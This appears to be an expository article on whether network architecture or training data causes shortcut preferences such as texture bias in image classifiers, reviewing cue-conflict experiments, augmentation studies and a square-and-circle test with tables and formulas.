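# Architecture versus Training Data as the Source of Shortcut Preferences in Neural Networks

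## What shortcut preferences are and how they are measured

A neural network is a large collection of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of its training examples correctly. In most training sets, several features predict the label. Photographs of cows, for instance, show a certain outline, a certain hide and very often grass. A network can score well by using any of these features, and it usually comes to rely on some and neglect the others. Which features it relies on matters only when they no longer occur together, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach. A shortcut preference is a network's tendency to rely on one predictive feature over another when the training examples allow either. Researchers disagree about where these preferences come from, and the two main candidates are the network's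 design and its training examples.

### One training set, two rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer fully connected network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A person would tell them apart by shape, but a rule that uses only position also labels every training picture correctly. The network learned the position rule, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and label.

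The examples could not have settled the matter. Write $f$ for the shape rule and $g$ for the position rule. For every training picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

$$f(x_i) = g(x_i) = y_i .$$

Training lowers a loss, which measures the network's total error on the training pictures. Both rules classify all of those pictures correctly, so the loss can't distinguish them. Testing on held-back pictures from the same source can't distinguish them either, nor can collecting more such pictures. Only a picture on which $f(x) \neq g(x)$, such as a star in a corner where moons appeared during training, can show which rule the network follows.

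Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a native speaker exclaim "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and a single example fits all of these meanings. Developmental psychologists answered that children must already have biases that rule out most of the candidates. One of these is the shape bias, a term that machine learning later adopted. Children tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape rather than things of the same colour or texture.

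A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label or reward in training but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues identify shortcuts by elimination. Of all possible rules, some fit the training pictures, and some of those also work on new pictures from the same source, which rules out memorization. Shortcut rules pass both tests but fail on pictures from a different source, where the intended rule still works. In the star-and-moon set, counting white pixels was a third rule that would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

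What counts as "intended" depends on what people want for a particular task. Ritter and colleagues point out that someone building a fruit classifier may well want colour to count for more than shape. The same ambiguity arises for agents that learn from rewards, where competently pursuing the wrong one of two rewarded goals is called goal misgeneralization.

### What counts as architecture and what counts as data

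A network's architecture includes its layers, the connections between them, and the activation functions that turn a unit's inputs into its output, but not the learned weights. Training data are the examples used to train the network, including those altered by augmentation, which means changing an image, for instance by cropping, blurring or recolouring it, while keeping its label. Engineers usually specify augmentation in the training code, but it belongs with the data because it changes the examples.

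Architecture and training data do not always have different effects. Geirhos and colleagues note that if an object's orientation should not affect its label, an engineer can either change the data by rotating the training images at random or change the architecture by building a network whose output does not change under rotation.

The training objective (what the loss rewards), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the random seed that sets the starting weights also influence a network, but they are neither architecture nor data. Geirhos and colleagues list the objective and the optimizer alongside architecture and data as sources of inductive bias. They write that the usual loss for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimizers tend towards simple functions.

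These remaining factors have measurable effects. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of the Inception network on the same images, varying only the seed, and tested whether each copy matched new objects by shape or by colour. On average the copies chose shape 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, although their accuracy was almost identical. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) varied the size of the optimizer's steps and found that networks trained with larger steps relied more on shape. An experiment that changes the architecture without controlling these other factors can therefore find a difference that the architecture didn't cause.

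Papers often report a training recipe, which includes augmentation, optimizer, regularization (penalties and other methods to discourage memorizing) and length of training. Augmentation counts as part of the training data, but the rest of the recipe does not. Two published networks with different architectures often have different recipes too, so a comparison between them reflects both differences.

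Many networks start from pretrained weights, which need separate care because they reflect the earlier training data. Ritter and colleagues built a Matching Network on top of features that Inception had already learned, and it inherited Inception's preference for shape over colour. The preference was 70% in the Matching Network and 68% in Inception, and across 45 Matching Networks built this way they found no evidence of a difference from the underlying Inception models.

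### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Much of the dispute concerns two architectures for images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position of the image, and each later layer applies further filters to the output of the one before. Because the same filter runs everywhere, a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues remark that this design would have kept a CNN from taking the position shortcut with the stars and moons. A single unit, however, receives information only from a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, which widens layer by layer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the patch that matters is smaller still. Pixels near the centre reach the unit by many paths and pixels at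 the edge by few, so influence falls off in a bell curve. In their simplest case, with $n$ layers of equally weighted $k \times k$ filters and no activation functions, the curve has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

Twenty layers of 3-by-3 filters have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the effective field has a standard deviation of only about 3.7 pixels. Skipping pixels between layers widens the effective field, which also grows during training in real networks.

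People say that CNNs favour local detail because their connections are local. A texture such as fur or elephant skin has similar statistics throughout, so a network can recognise it from a small patch, but to recognise an outline it has to combine information from distant parts of the image over many layers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) argues that local connections can lose the global context and so encourage classification by texture.

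A vision transformer (ViT), by contrast, can combine information from any two parts of an image in its first layer. In the design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network cuts an image into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from an image of 224 by 224. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second list, a position embedding, that represents the patch's place in the sequence. Self-attention then computes a query, a key and a value from each patch. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all patches, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. The position embeddings initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn it. According to *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024),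 a CNN has a built-in spatial hierarchy, a built-in emphasis on neighbouring pixels and a consistent response to shifted patterns, while a ViT drops the hierarchy and weakens the other two.

This is why one would expect a ViT to favour global layout, but the architecture allows this without requiring it. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far across the image attention reached. In ViTs trained on some 300 million images, the lowest layers combined local with global attention. In large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy was much worse. A CNN's early layers are limited to local regions by design, whereas the range of a ViT's early layers depends on its training data, so it is awkward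 to treat architecture and data as rival causes.

### The cue-conflict test

To find out which feature a trained network relies on, an experimenter needs images in which the features indicate different categories. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images for shape and texture. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and kept only pictures that all four of the CNNs they tested classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface style of another, to produce cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made five images for every pairing of categories, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same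 category.

For each image the experimenter records whether the network's answer matches the shape, the texture or neither. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 fine-grained classes, so its answers first go into the 16 broad ones, with "tabby cat" counting as "cat". The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}} .$$

Take ResNet-50, a much-studied CNN with 50 layers. In one of the training runs by Hermann and colleagues it gave the shape label on 11.7% of the images and the texture label on 48.4%. Its shape bias is

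$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} \approx 19.5\% .$$

For the other 40% or so of the images, nearly 480 out of 1,200, the network's answer matches neither label, and the score excludes them. With a shape bias of 19.5%, the network therefore recognised the shape in roughly a ninth of all the images, not a fifth.

The shape bias score can also rise with little gain in recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with one that had first learned to detect how far an image had been rotated from upright. The share of shape answers was similar, at 13.5% and 14.2%. Texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, which accounts for most of the rise in shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. Both shares are therefore worth checking wherever a paper reports them.

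People choose the shape far more often than CNNs do on this test. Geirhos and colleagues showed the images to ten observers for a fraction of a second each and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three CNNs. Another ten observers, told to ignore the shape and pick the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

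The formula is still used, with small variations. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes a score for each category and reports the median. Scores for separately trained ResNet-50s differ by two or three points from paper to paper, so small gaps between published scores mean little. The images also have faults. Some of the textures contain traces of an outline, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates, and masking the background raised one ResNet-50's score from 21.4% to 66.3% in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022).

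### Three views of the cause

One view, which Hermann and colleagues defend, is that the statistics of the training data, including augmentation, have the most influence on which feature a network relies on. A second view is that architecture has the most influence, because the way the layers connect makes some features easier to compute than others, whatever the training examples. A third is that most deep networks, regardless of design, come to rely on the predictive feature that is easiest to extract.

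The third view distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Shape and position had equal predictivity in the star-and-moon pictures, so a difference in availability would explain why the network relied on position. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) hold a version of this view, writing that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". But they add that what is easy depends on architecture, data, objective and optimizer together. If that fully explains availability, the third view reduces to the other two. It is a distinct view only if the same features are easy to extract for networks of different designs, and only if researchers can measure availability without inferring it from the feature the network ended up using.

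## The case that training data decides

Hermann and colleagues varied a CNN's training data, architecture and training objective, and concluded that "the statistics of the training dataset are the most important factor" in whether it classifies by shape or by texture. People see objects in poor light, through rain, at a distance and out of focus, and usually see the whole object. Image collections like ImageNet consist largely of well-lit photographs, and standard training code enlarges random pieces of them. Fur and feathers stay visible in these pieces, but outlines often don't. A CNN that relies on texture may simply have learned the cue that was most useful in its training images. If so, the same CNN should switch to shape when trained on images where texture is unreliable, and using a different CNN with the original images should change the preference much less.

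### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the cue-conflict test, suspected that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require shape. Their evidence came from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that use small patches of an image and ignore how they are arranged. On ImageNet, a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide has the right class among its five best guesses for 86.4% of images (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches 9 pixels wide, too small to contain the outline of almost any object, a BagNet still reaches 70.0%.

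Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet designed to make texture useless for classification. Each picture is repainted once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur's outline mostly survives and the picture keeps its label, but brushstrokes unrelated to lemurs replace the original texture. The dataset uses a faster style-transfer method than the cue-conflict images do, so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single method.

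Geirhos and colleagues then used the BagNets to check that the repainting had removed the local cues. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the 9-pixel version reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0% on that dataset and the 33-pixel version reached 48.9%. A ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of a picture, reached 79.0% after the same training.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16, two older CNNs, gave similar results. The authors concluded that the texture bias of CNNs is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas one trained on photographs had only 16.4% on stylized images. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the stylized training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the network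 trained on stylized images had seen the photographs before.

Further training can also reverse the preference. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that further training on ordinary ImageNet returned the stylized network to a texture bias of 79.7% (a shape bias of about 20%). The architecture stayed the same, and the preference matched the most recent training set.

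The Stylized-ImageNet result is strong evidence that data can override whatever preference a CNN has, but weaker evidence about where that preference comes from. Only shape predicts the label in Stylized-ImageNet, so a network has to use shape to classify the images correctly. Someone who believes that the architecture of CNNs favours texture would therefore expect the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar texture bias in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a separate photograph collection, so the bias is not peculiar to ImageNet. It could come from something everyday photographs share (medical and satellite images offer other cues) or from something CNNs share.

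### Learning shape when shape is the label

Hermann and colleagues asked whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They used Navon figures, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s to study how people perceive wholes and parts. Each figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many little S's. The large letter represents shape and the small one texture. Since both are letters and differ mainly in size, comparing them is fairer than comparing an elephant's outline with its skin.

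The researchers drew large letters made of copies of a different, smaller letter. They used every pair of letters at five positions, 3,250 figures in all, and tilted each by up to 45 degrees. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the large letter, and separately to name the small one. In the large-letter task they held back three of the small letters for testing, so the network had to recognise an H made of letters it had never seen as small letters. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. They inferred from this that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive bias of CNNs.

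The experiment doesn't fully support this inference. In each task only one of the two letters predicted the label, so the experiment didn't test which feature a network favours when both are available. A network could learn either feature easily and still favour one. In the same paper, architecture clearly limited what one network could learn. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and cue-conflict images. An ordinary CNN doesn't have this limitation, but it could still prefer texture even though it can learn shape.

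Another of their experiments shows that CNNs trained on ImageNet retain a good deal of information about shape even while they classify images by texture. The researchers froze the trained networks and trained a linear classifier on the output of a late layer to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional block, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would give 6.25% in each case. Shape was harder to identify from the layers that follow, which turn the network's features into a class.

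### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

If the data matter most, small, realistic changes to them should also have an effect. Hermann and colleagues began with cropping. Standard training code picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of a picture and stretches it to full size. The researchers suspected that this makes shape an unreliable cue, since a crop may show only a dog's flank. They compared random cropping with a fixed crop from the centre.

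| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping lowered the shape bias of all four networks by 5 to 9 points. Engineers routinely use it to improve accuracy, so some of the texture bias that researchers had attributed to CNNs came from the training code.

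Starting from the ResNet-50 with random crops, which had a shape bias of 19.5%, they then applied one augmentation at a time to half of the training images. Random noise raised the score to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and a filter that keeps mainly edges to 24.8%. Quarter turns left the score almost unchanged at 19.4%, and blanking out a square of the image raised it to 21.4%. These results fit the explanation, because noise and blur damage fine surface detail, while rotation leaves textures such as fur recognisable.

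The large effects came from combining these changes. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
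| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmentation of 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + 270 passes through the data instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network chooses shape more often than texture, although it was not trained on any repainted pictures. The share of shape answers more than triples, so the rise in shape bias reflects a gain in recognising shapes as well as a loss of texture answers. One of the steps, longer training, doesn't change the data. It accounts for 7.0 of the 42.7 points, and augmentation accounts for the other 35.7.

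### Keeping the data and changing the rest

The argument is also that objective and architecture matter less. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with several objectives that don't use labels. To score each network, they froze its convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with ImageNet labels. An AlexNet trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 47.0%, against 29.8% for one trained on labels. The Exemplar objective trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. With it, AlexNet scored 29.9%, almost the same as with labels, but ResNet-50 scored 14.4%, against 21.9% with labels.

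The most informative comparison involves SimCLR, which also trains a network to match copies of a photograph, altered by random crops, colour distortion and blur. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same augmentations scored 40.4%, so the augmentations were enough to explain the improvement without SimCLR's objective.

To test architecture, they used CORnet, a family of networks modelled on the primate visual pathway. People rely on shape, so a more brain-like design might too. CORnet-S, the version that best matched brain and behavioural measurements, scored 20.3%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. CORnet-Z, the simplest version, scored 14.9%, and CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it, scored 36.7%. They interpreted these results as showing no special advantage for brain-like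 designs. The gap of almost 22 points within the family suggests that architecture may still matter considerably, but the evidence isn't clean because they used published weights and did not control how each version had been trained.

They also replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention and kept the training settings the same. The shape bias hardly changed, going from 23.2% with convolution to 20.2% with attention. This is good evidence that the convolution operation itself does not cause the texture bias. But each position in the attention network could attend only to a 7-by-7 neighbourhood, so its connections were still local. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when any part of an image can exchange information with any other, as in a vision transformer.

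### Comparing the sizes of the effects

It is harder to show that data matter *most* than that they matter. When only one thing was changed at a time, architecture had the larger effect. Under random crops, adding noise raised the ResNet-50's shape bias by about 11 points, more than any other single augmentation. Under the same cropping, shape bias ranged from 11.2% to 28.2% across the four architectures in the first table, a span of 17 points.

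The 17-point gap between AlexNet and VGG16, the networks at the two extremes, is difficult to attribute to anything but architecture, because Hermann and colleagues trained both with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of passes through the data. The middle of the ranking is less secure, since they trained ResNet-50 on 4,096 images at a time instead of 64 and used a different learning-rate schedule.

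Other figures in the same paper support the case for data a little more strongly. When the researchers added noise to a ResNet-50 trained with centre crops, its shape bias rose from 25.2% to 42.2%, also 17 points. The effect of an augmentation evidently depends on the others used with it. Software and training details can matter as much as architecture or data. Geirhos and colleagues first measured a shape bias of 42.9% for a version of AlexNet built with the Caffe software library, and later 25.3% for one built with PyTorch and trained with random crops.

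Hermann and colleagues base their conclusion on comparing the combined effect of several data changes with the effects of single architecture changes. This comparison is fair for an engineer who wants a shape-biased network, because augmentations are easy to combine and none of the architectures tested reached 50% with ordinary augmentation. But it is a poor way to apportion causes, because the size of each effect depends on how extreme the experimenters' choices were. Four CNNs are a narrow sample of possible architectures, while augmentation can go as far as repainting every image. The experiments support the view that changing the data is the more effective way to change a given CNN's preferences, but they don't show that data explain why two CNNs trained on the same images differ.

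### A developmental visual diet

The most striking recent results for the data view come from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their sight improves over years. The researchers turned measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into filters for training images. The filters weaken as the simulated age $t$ rises during training.

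The colour filter mixes a grey version of the image with the full-colour version:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\, I_{\text{RGB}} ,$$

where $S_t$ is sensitivity to colour and grows from 0 in newborns to 1 in adults. A second filter blurs the image in line with visual acuity. For an image 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.

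The contrast filter is less familiar. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes every pattern whose strength falls below a threshold

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\, 1)} .$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, $C_t$ is sensitivity to contrast on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants that set how severe the filter is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. Strong patterns tend to carry an object's overall structure and weak ones its surface texture, so the filter removes much of the texture early in training.

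On ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had a shape bias of 0.34. Lu and colleagues trained three versions on the filtered images. The version tuned for recognition accuracy scored 0.70, a balanced version 0.83 and the version tuned for shape 0.90. Adults score about 0.96. The balanced version's training schedule also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including two vision transformers. This supports the data view better than any result from a single CNN, because the same change to the data worked on such different designs.

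The researchers also trained networks with every combination of the three filters. With the contrast filter alone, shape bias reached 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together. Blur alone gave 0.41, and blur with the colour filter gave 0.44. Earlier work had concentrated on blur, which contributed little here. They trained each combination only once, but the gap of about 30 points between contrast and blur is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

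In a further control, the researchers tested whether image order matters by shuffling the same filter settings in time, so that the network saw newborn and adult vision in random order. They trained three copies of the network in each condition. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones. This complicates the claim that dataset statistics decide a network's preferences, because shuffling leaves those statistics unchanged. But an engineer can still control the order of training examples without changing the architecture, so the finding broadens the data view more than it undermines it.

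The early preference for shape also lasted as the images became sharper. This is surprising because the stylized ResNet-50 went back to texture after further training on ordinary photographs. Cropping may be part of the reason, since Lu and colleagues avoided the small random crops that standard ImageNet training uses, but they did not test this explanation.

They also found that a network can have a high shape bias score and still recognise shapes poorly in other settings. They tested this with pictures of scenes arranged to form a hidden object, such as buildings and streets that together outline a cat. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images named the hidden shape in 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for their most shape-biased network, which was trained on filtered ImageNet images. These results don't show whether such training also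 weakens shortcuts unrelated to texture. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies a similar idea to networks that learn from unlabelled videos, with training that moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and reports more robust object recognition.

### What a higher shape bias costs

Training a network to rely on shape often makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs. The stacked augmentations of Hermann and colleagues lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1%. Geirhos and colleagues reported that training on Stylized-ImageNet alone lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%, while training on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together gave 74.6%. Some loss is to be expected because ImageNet's training and test pictures come from the same source and texture is a useful feature in both, so a network that neglects texture loses useful information.

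Geirhos and colleagues trained a network called Shape-ResNet on both sets and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet. It reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly higher than the standard network. But fine-tuning on ImageNet had restored the stylized network's texture bias, so Shape-ResNet's accuracy is weak evidence about whether relying on shape helps.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the augmentation. In the table of stacked augmentations, colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points with no loss of accuracy, and almost all of the loss came with noise, larger crops and the steps after them. The ResNet-50 trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentations had a higher shape bias than its counterpart (40.4% against 21.9%) and was slightly more accurate (76.3% against 75.8%). When Hermann and colleagues compared 16 successful architectures trained with the same settings, the more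 accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher shape bias, however, since VGG16 was far more accurate than AlexNet under the same random crops but had a much lower shape bias.

Relying on shape helps on images that lack the usual textures. With the full stack of augmentations, the ResNet-50's accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Colour distortion alone had brought it to 28.1%, and the last two steps raised the shape bias by another 13 points without improving sketch accuracy. On ordinary photographs, the developmental diet also had mixed effects. Lu and colleagues' balanced version lost 4.3 points of accuracy on ecoset, while the version with a shape bias of 0.70 improved from 63.0% to 65.0%.

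## The case that architecture decides

A CNN trained on ordinary photographs could classify most of them by shape, texture or both, but it mostly uses texture. One explanation is that its layers make local detail easy to use and the arrangement of parts hard to use, so it relies on local detail whenever both predict the label. Kayyam (2026) defends this view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that more data and augmentation will not remove the texture bias of CNNs, and that engineers need new architectures.

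### Small filters, pooling and a simple classifier

The argument begins with the small receptive fields of a CNN's early layers, which are enough to identify fur, bark or fabric. Pooling then discards information about position. A max-pooling layer passes on the strongest response in each small window without recording where in the window it occurred. This makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the object. Many CNNs, including ResNet-50, end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. Write $h(p)$ for the list of feature values at position $p$, $N$ for the number of positions and $w_c$ for the classifier's weights for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the score for the class is

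$$s_c = w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_p h(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_c \cdot h(p) .$$

The score is the average of the evidence at all positions, so moving the feature values around doesn't change it. If the features describe only small regions, an elephant and a jumble of elephant parts can get the same score. And if local features already separate the classes, the loss becomes small, so further training does little to teach the network outlines.

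In a deep CNN, however, $h(p)$ can depend on much of the image, so earlier layers can detect how parts are arranged before the averaging. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) argue in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* that CNNs can learn such spatial relations. The architectural view is more plausible as a claim about what CNNs learn most easily than about what they can compute.

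The evidence on pooling is mixed. Hermann and colleagues found that ResNet-50 loses shape information late in the network, at the final averaging, as the argument predicts. But averaging a 7-by-7 grid also leaves a classifier with 49 times fewer numbers to work from, and shape also became harder to identify in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which do no averaging. VGG16 doesn't fit the argument well either. It passes a 7-by-7 grid to its classifying layers without averaging, yet its shape bias under random crops was lower than ResNet-50's.

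### How far local patches go on ImageNet

BagNets, the patch-based networks used to check Stylized-ImageNet, show how well a classifier can do without global shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field, so each $h(p)$ depends on a single patch. Even with patches 17 pixels wide, each about 0.6% of the image's area, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

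Because the score is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could check which patches counted as evidence for a class. Evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from patches of fingers against a greenish background, since people hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. The model labeled one picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of the edges of some cucumber pieces.

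Ordinary CNNs behave like this to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local texture statistics but destroys the layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The comparison favours VGG-16 because the algorithm matches the statistics of a VGG network's features.

Their second test doesn't have this problem. They covered several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the loss from covering all the patches equals the sum of the separate losses:

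$$s(x) - s\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(s(x) - s(x + \delta_i)\big) ,$$

where $x$ is the image and $\delta_i$ is the change that covers patch $i$. BagNets obey this equation exactly when the patches are far enough apart. For such a network, five loose wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than one complete bicycle. VGG-16 came close to obeying it for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks departed from it further.

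Brendel and Bethge also covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet. The squares made up about an eighth of the image, and covering them affected deeper networks less. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, but only to 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the differences suggest that architecture affects how much a network combines distant parts of an image. They also weaken the claim that convolution confines a network to local detail.

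The BagNet results fit the data view equally well, and Brendel and Bethge blame the task at least as much as the architecture, writing that a richer representation "is not necessary to solve the task". To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs training images in which shape predicts the label as reliably as texture does.

### Squares and circles

Kayyam built such a training set of 5,000 images, each 28 pixels wide, in which every square has a striped texture and every circle a dotted one. Shape or texture alone is enough to classify every image. The objects vary in size and position, so position can't serve as a shortcut.

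Kayyam trained an ordinary CNN, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a sparse CNN on these images. The MLP consists of fully connected layers and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. In the sparse CNN, only some of the units may be active at once. Each network trained for ten passes through the data without augmentation or regularization, and Kayyam averaged the results of ten runs.

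| Test condition | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Both cues | Striped squares and dotted circles, as in training |
| Conflict | Dotted squares and striped circles |
| Texture only | Stripes or dots across the whole image |
| Shape only | Squares and circles without either texture |

All four networks classified the first kind of image almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell sharply on the conflict images because they classified them by texture, even though shape had been just as reliable in training. They were also consistently more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam obtained similar results with textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing).

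The design addresses some disputes about method. The texture in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images covers the background as well as the object. Kayyam confined it to the object, as Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had done. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one cue at a time and reached the opposite conclusion from Kayyam's. Kayyam objects that this method leaves traces of the suppressed cue. In the square-and-circle experiment, cue conflict and cue suppression gave the same result.

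The result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that texture bias comes from ImageNet, because training involved no random crops that could have hidden the outlines and no fine-grained dog breeds that could have made texture more useful than shape. The finding that CNNs learn shape easily doesn't contradict this result, since only one cue predicted the label in that test, whereas both did here.

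### The same preference without convolution

The results for the MLP are harder to reconcile with Kayyam's conclusion. An MLP has no small filters or pooling, but it also did better with texture than with shape. Kayyam writes that in an MLP "texture reliance must emerge from data alone". If so, these training images are enough to produce a texture preference, and they could contribute to the CNN's preference too.

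The vision transformer is a weaker counterexample because it first turns each patch into a list of numbers, so it still handles local detail separately. Convolution can't be the whole cause of a preference that also appears without it, but it may strengthen that preference. A clearly stronger preference in the CNN than in the MLP would be evidence that it does.

The images may also explain the preference for texture. A circle covers about 79% of a square of the same width, so for objects 12 pixels wide, the two shapes differ in only about 31 of 144 pixels, all near the corners. The texture fills the whole object. Shape and texture were equally reliable, but texture was probably easier for almost any network to extract. A small filter can also detect a right angle, so the CNN could have classified by shape without combining distant parts of the image. It still followed texture, which is a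 further problem for the locality argument.

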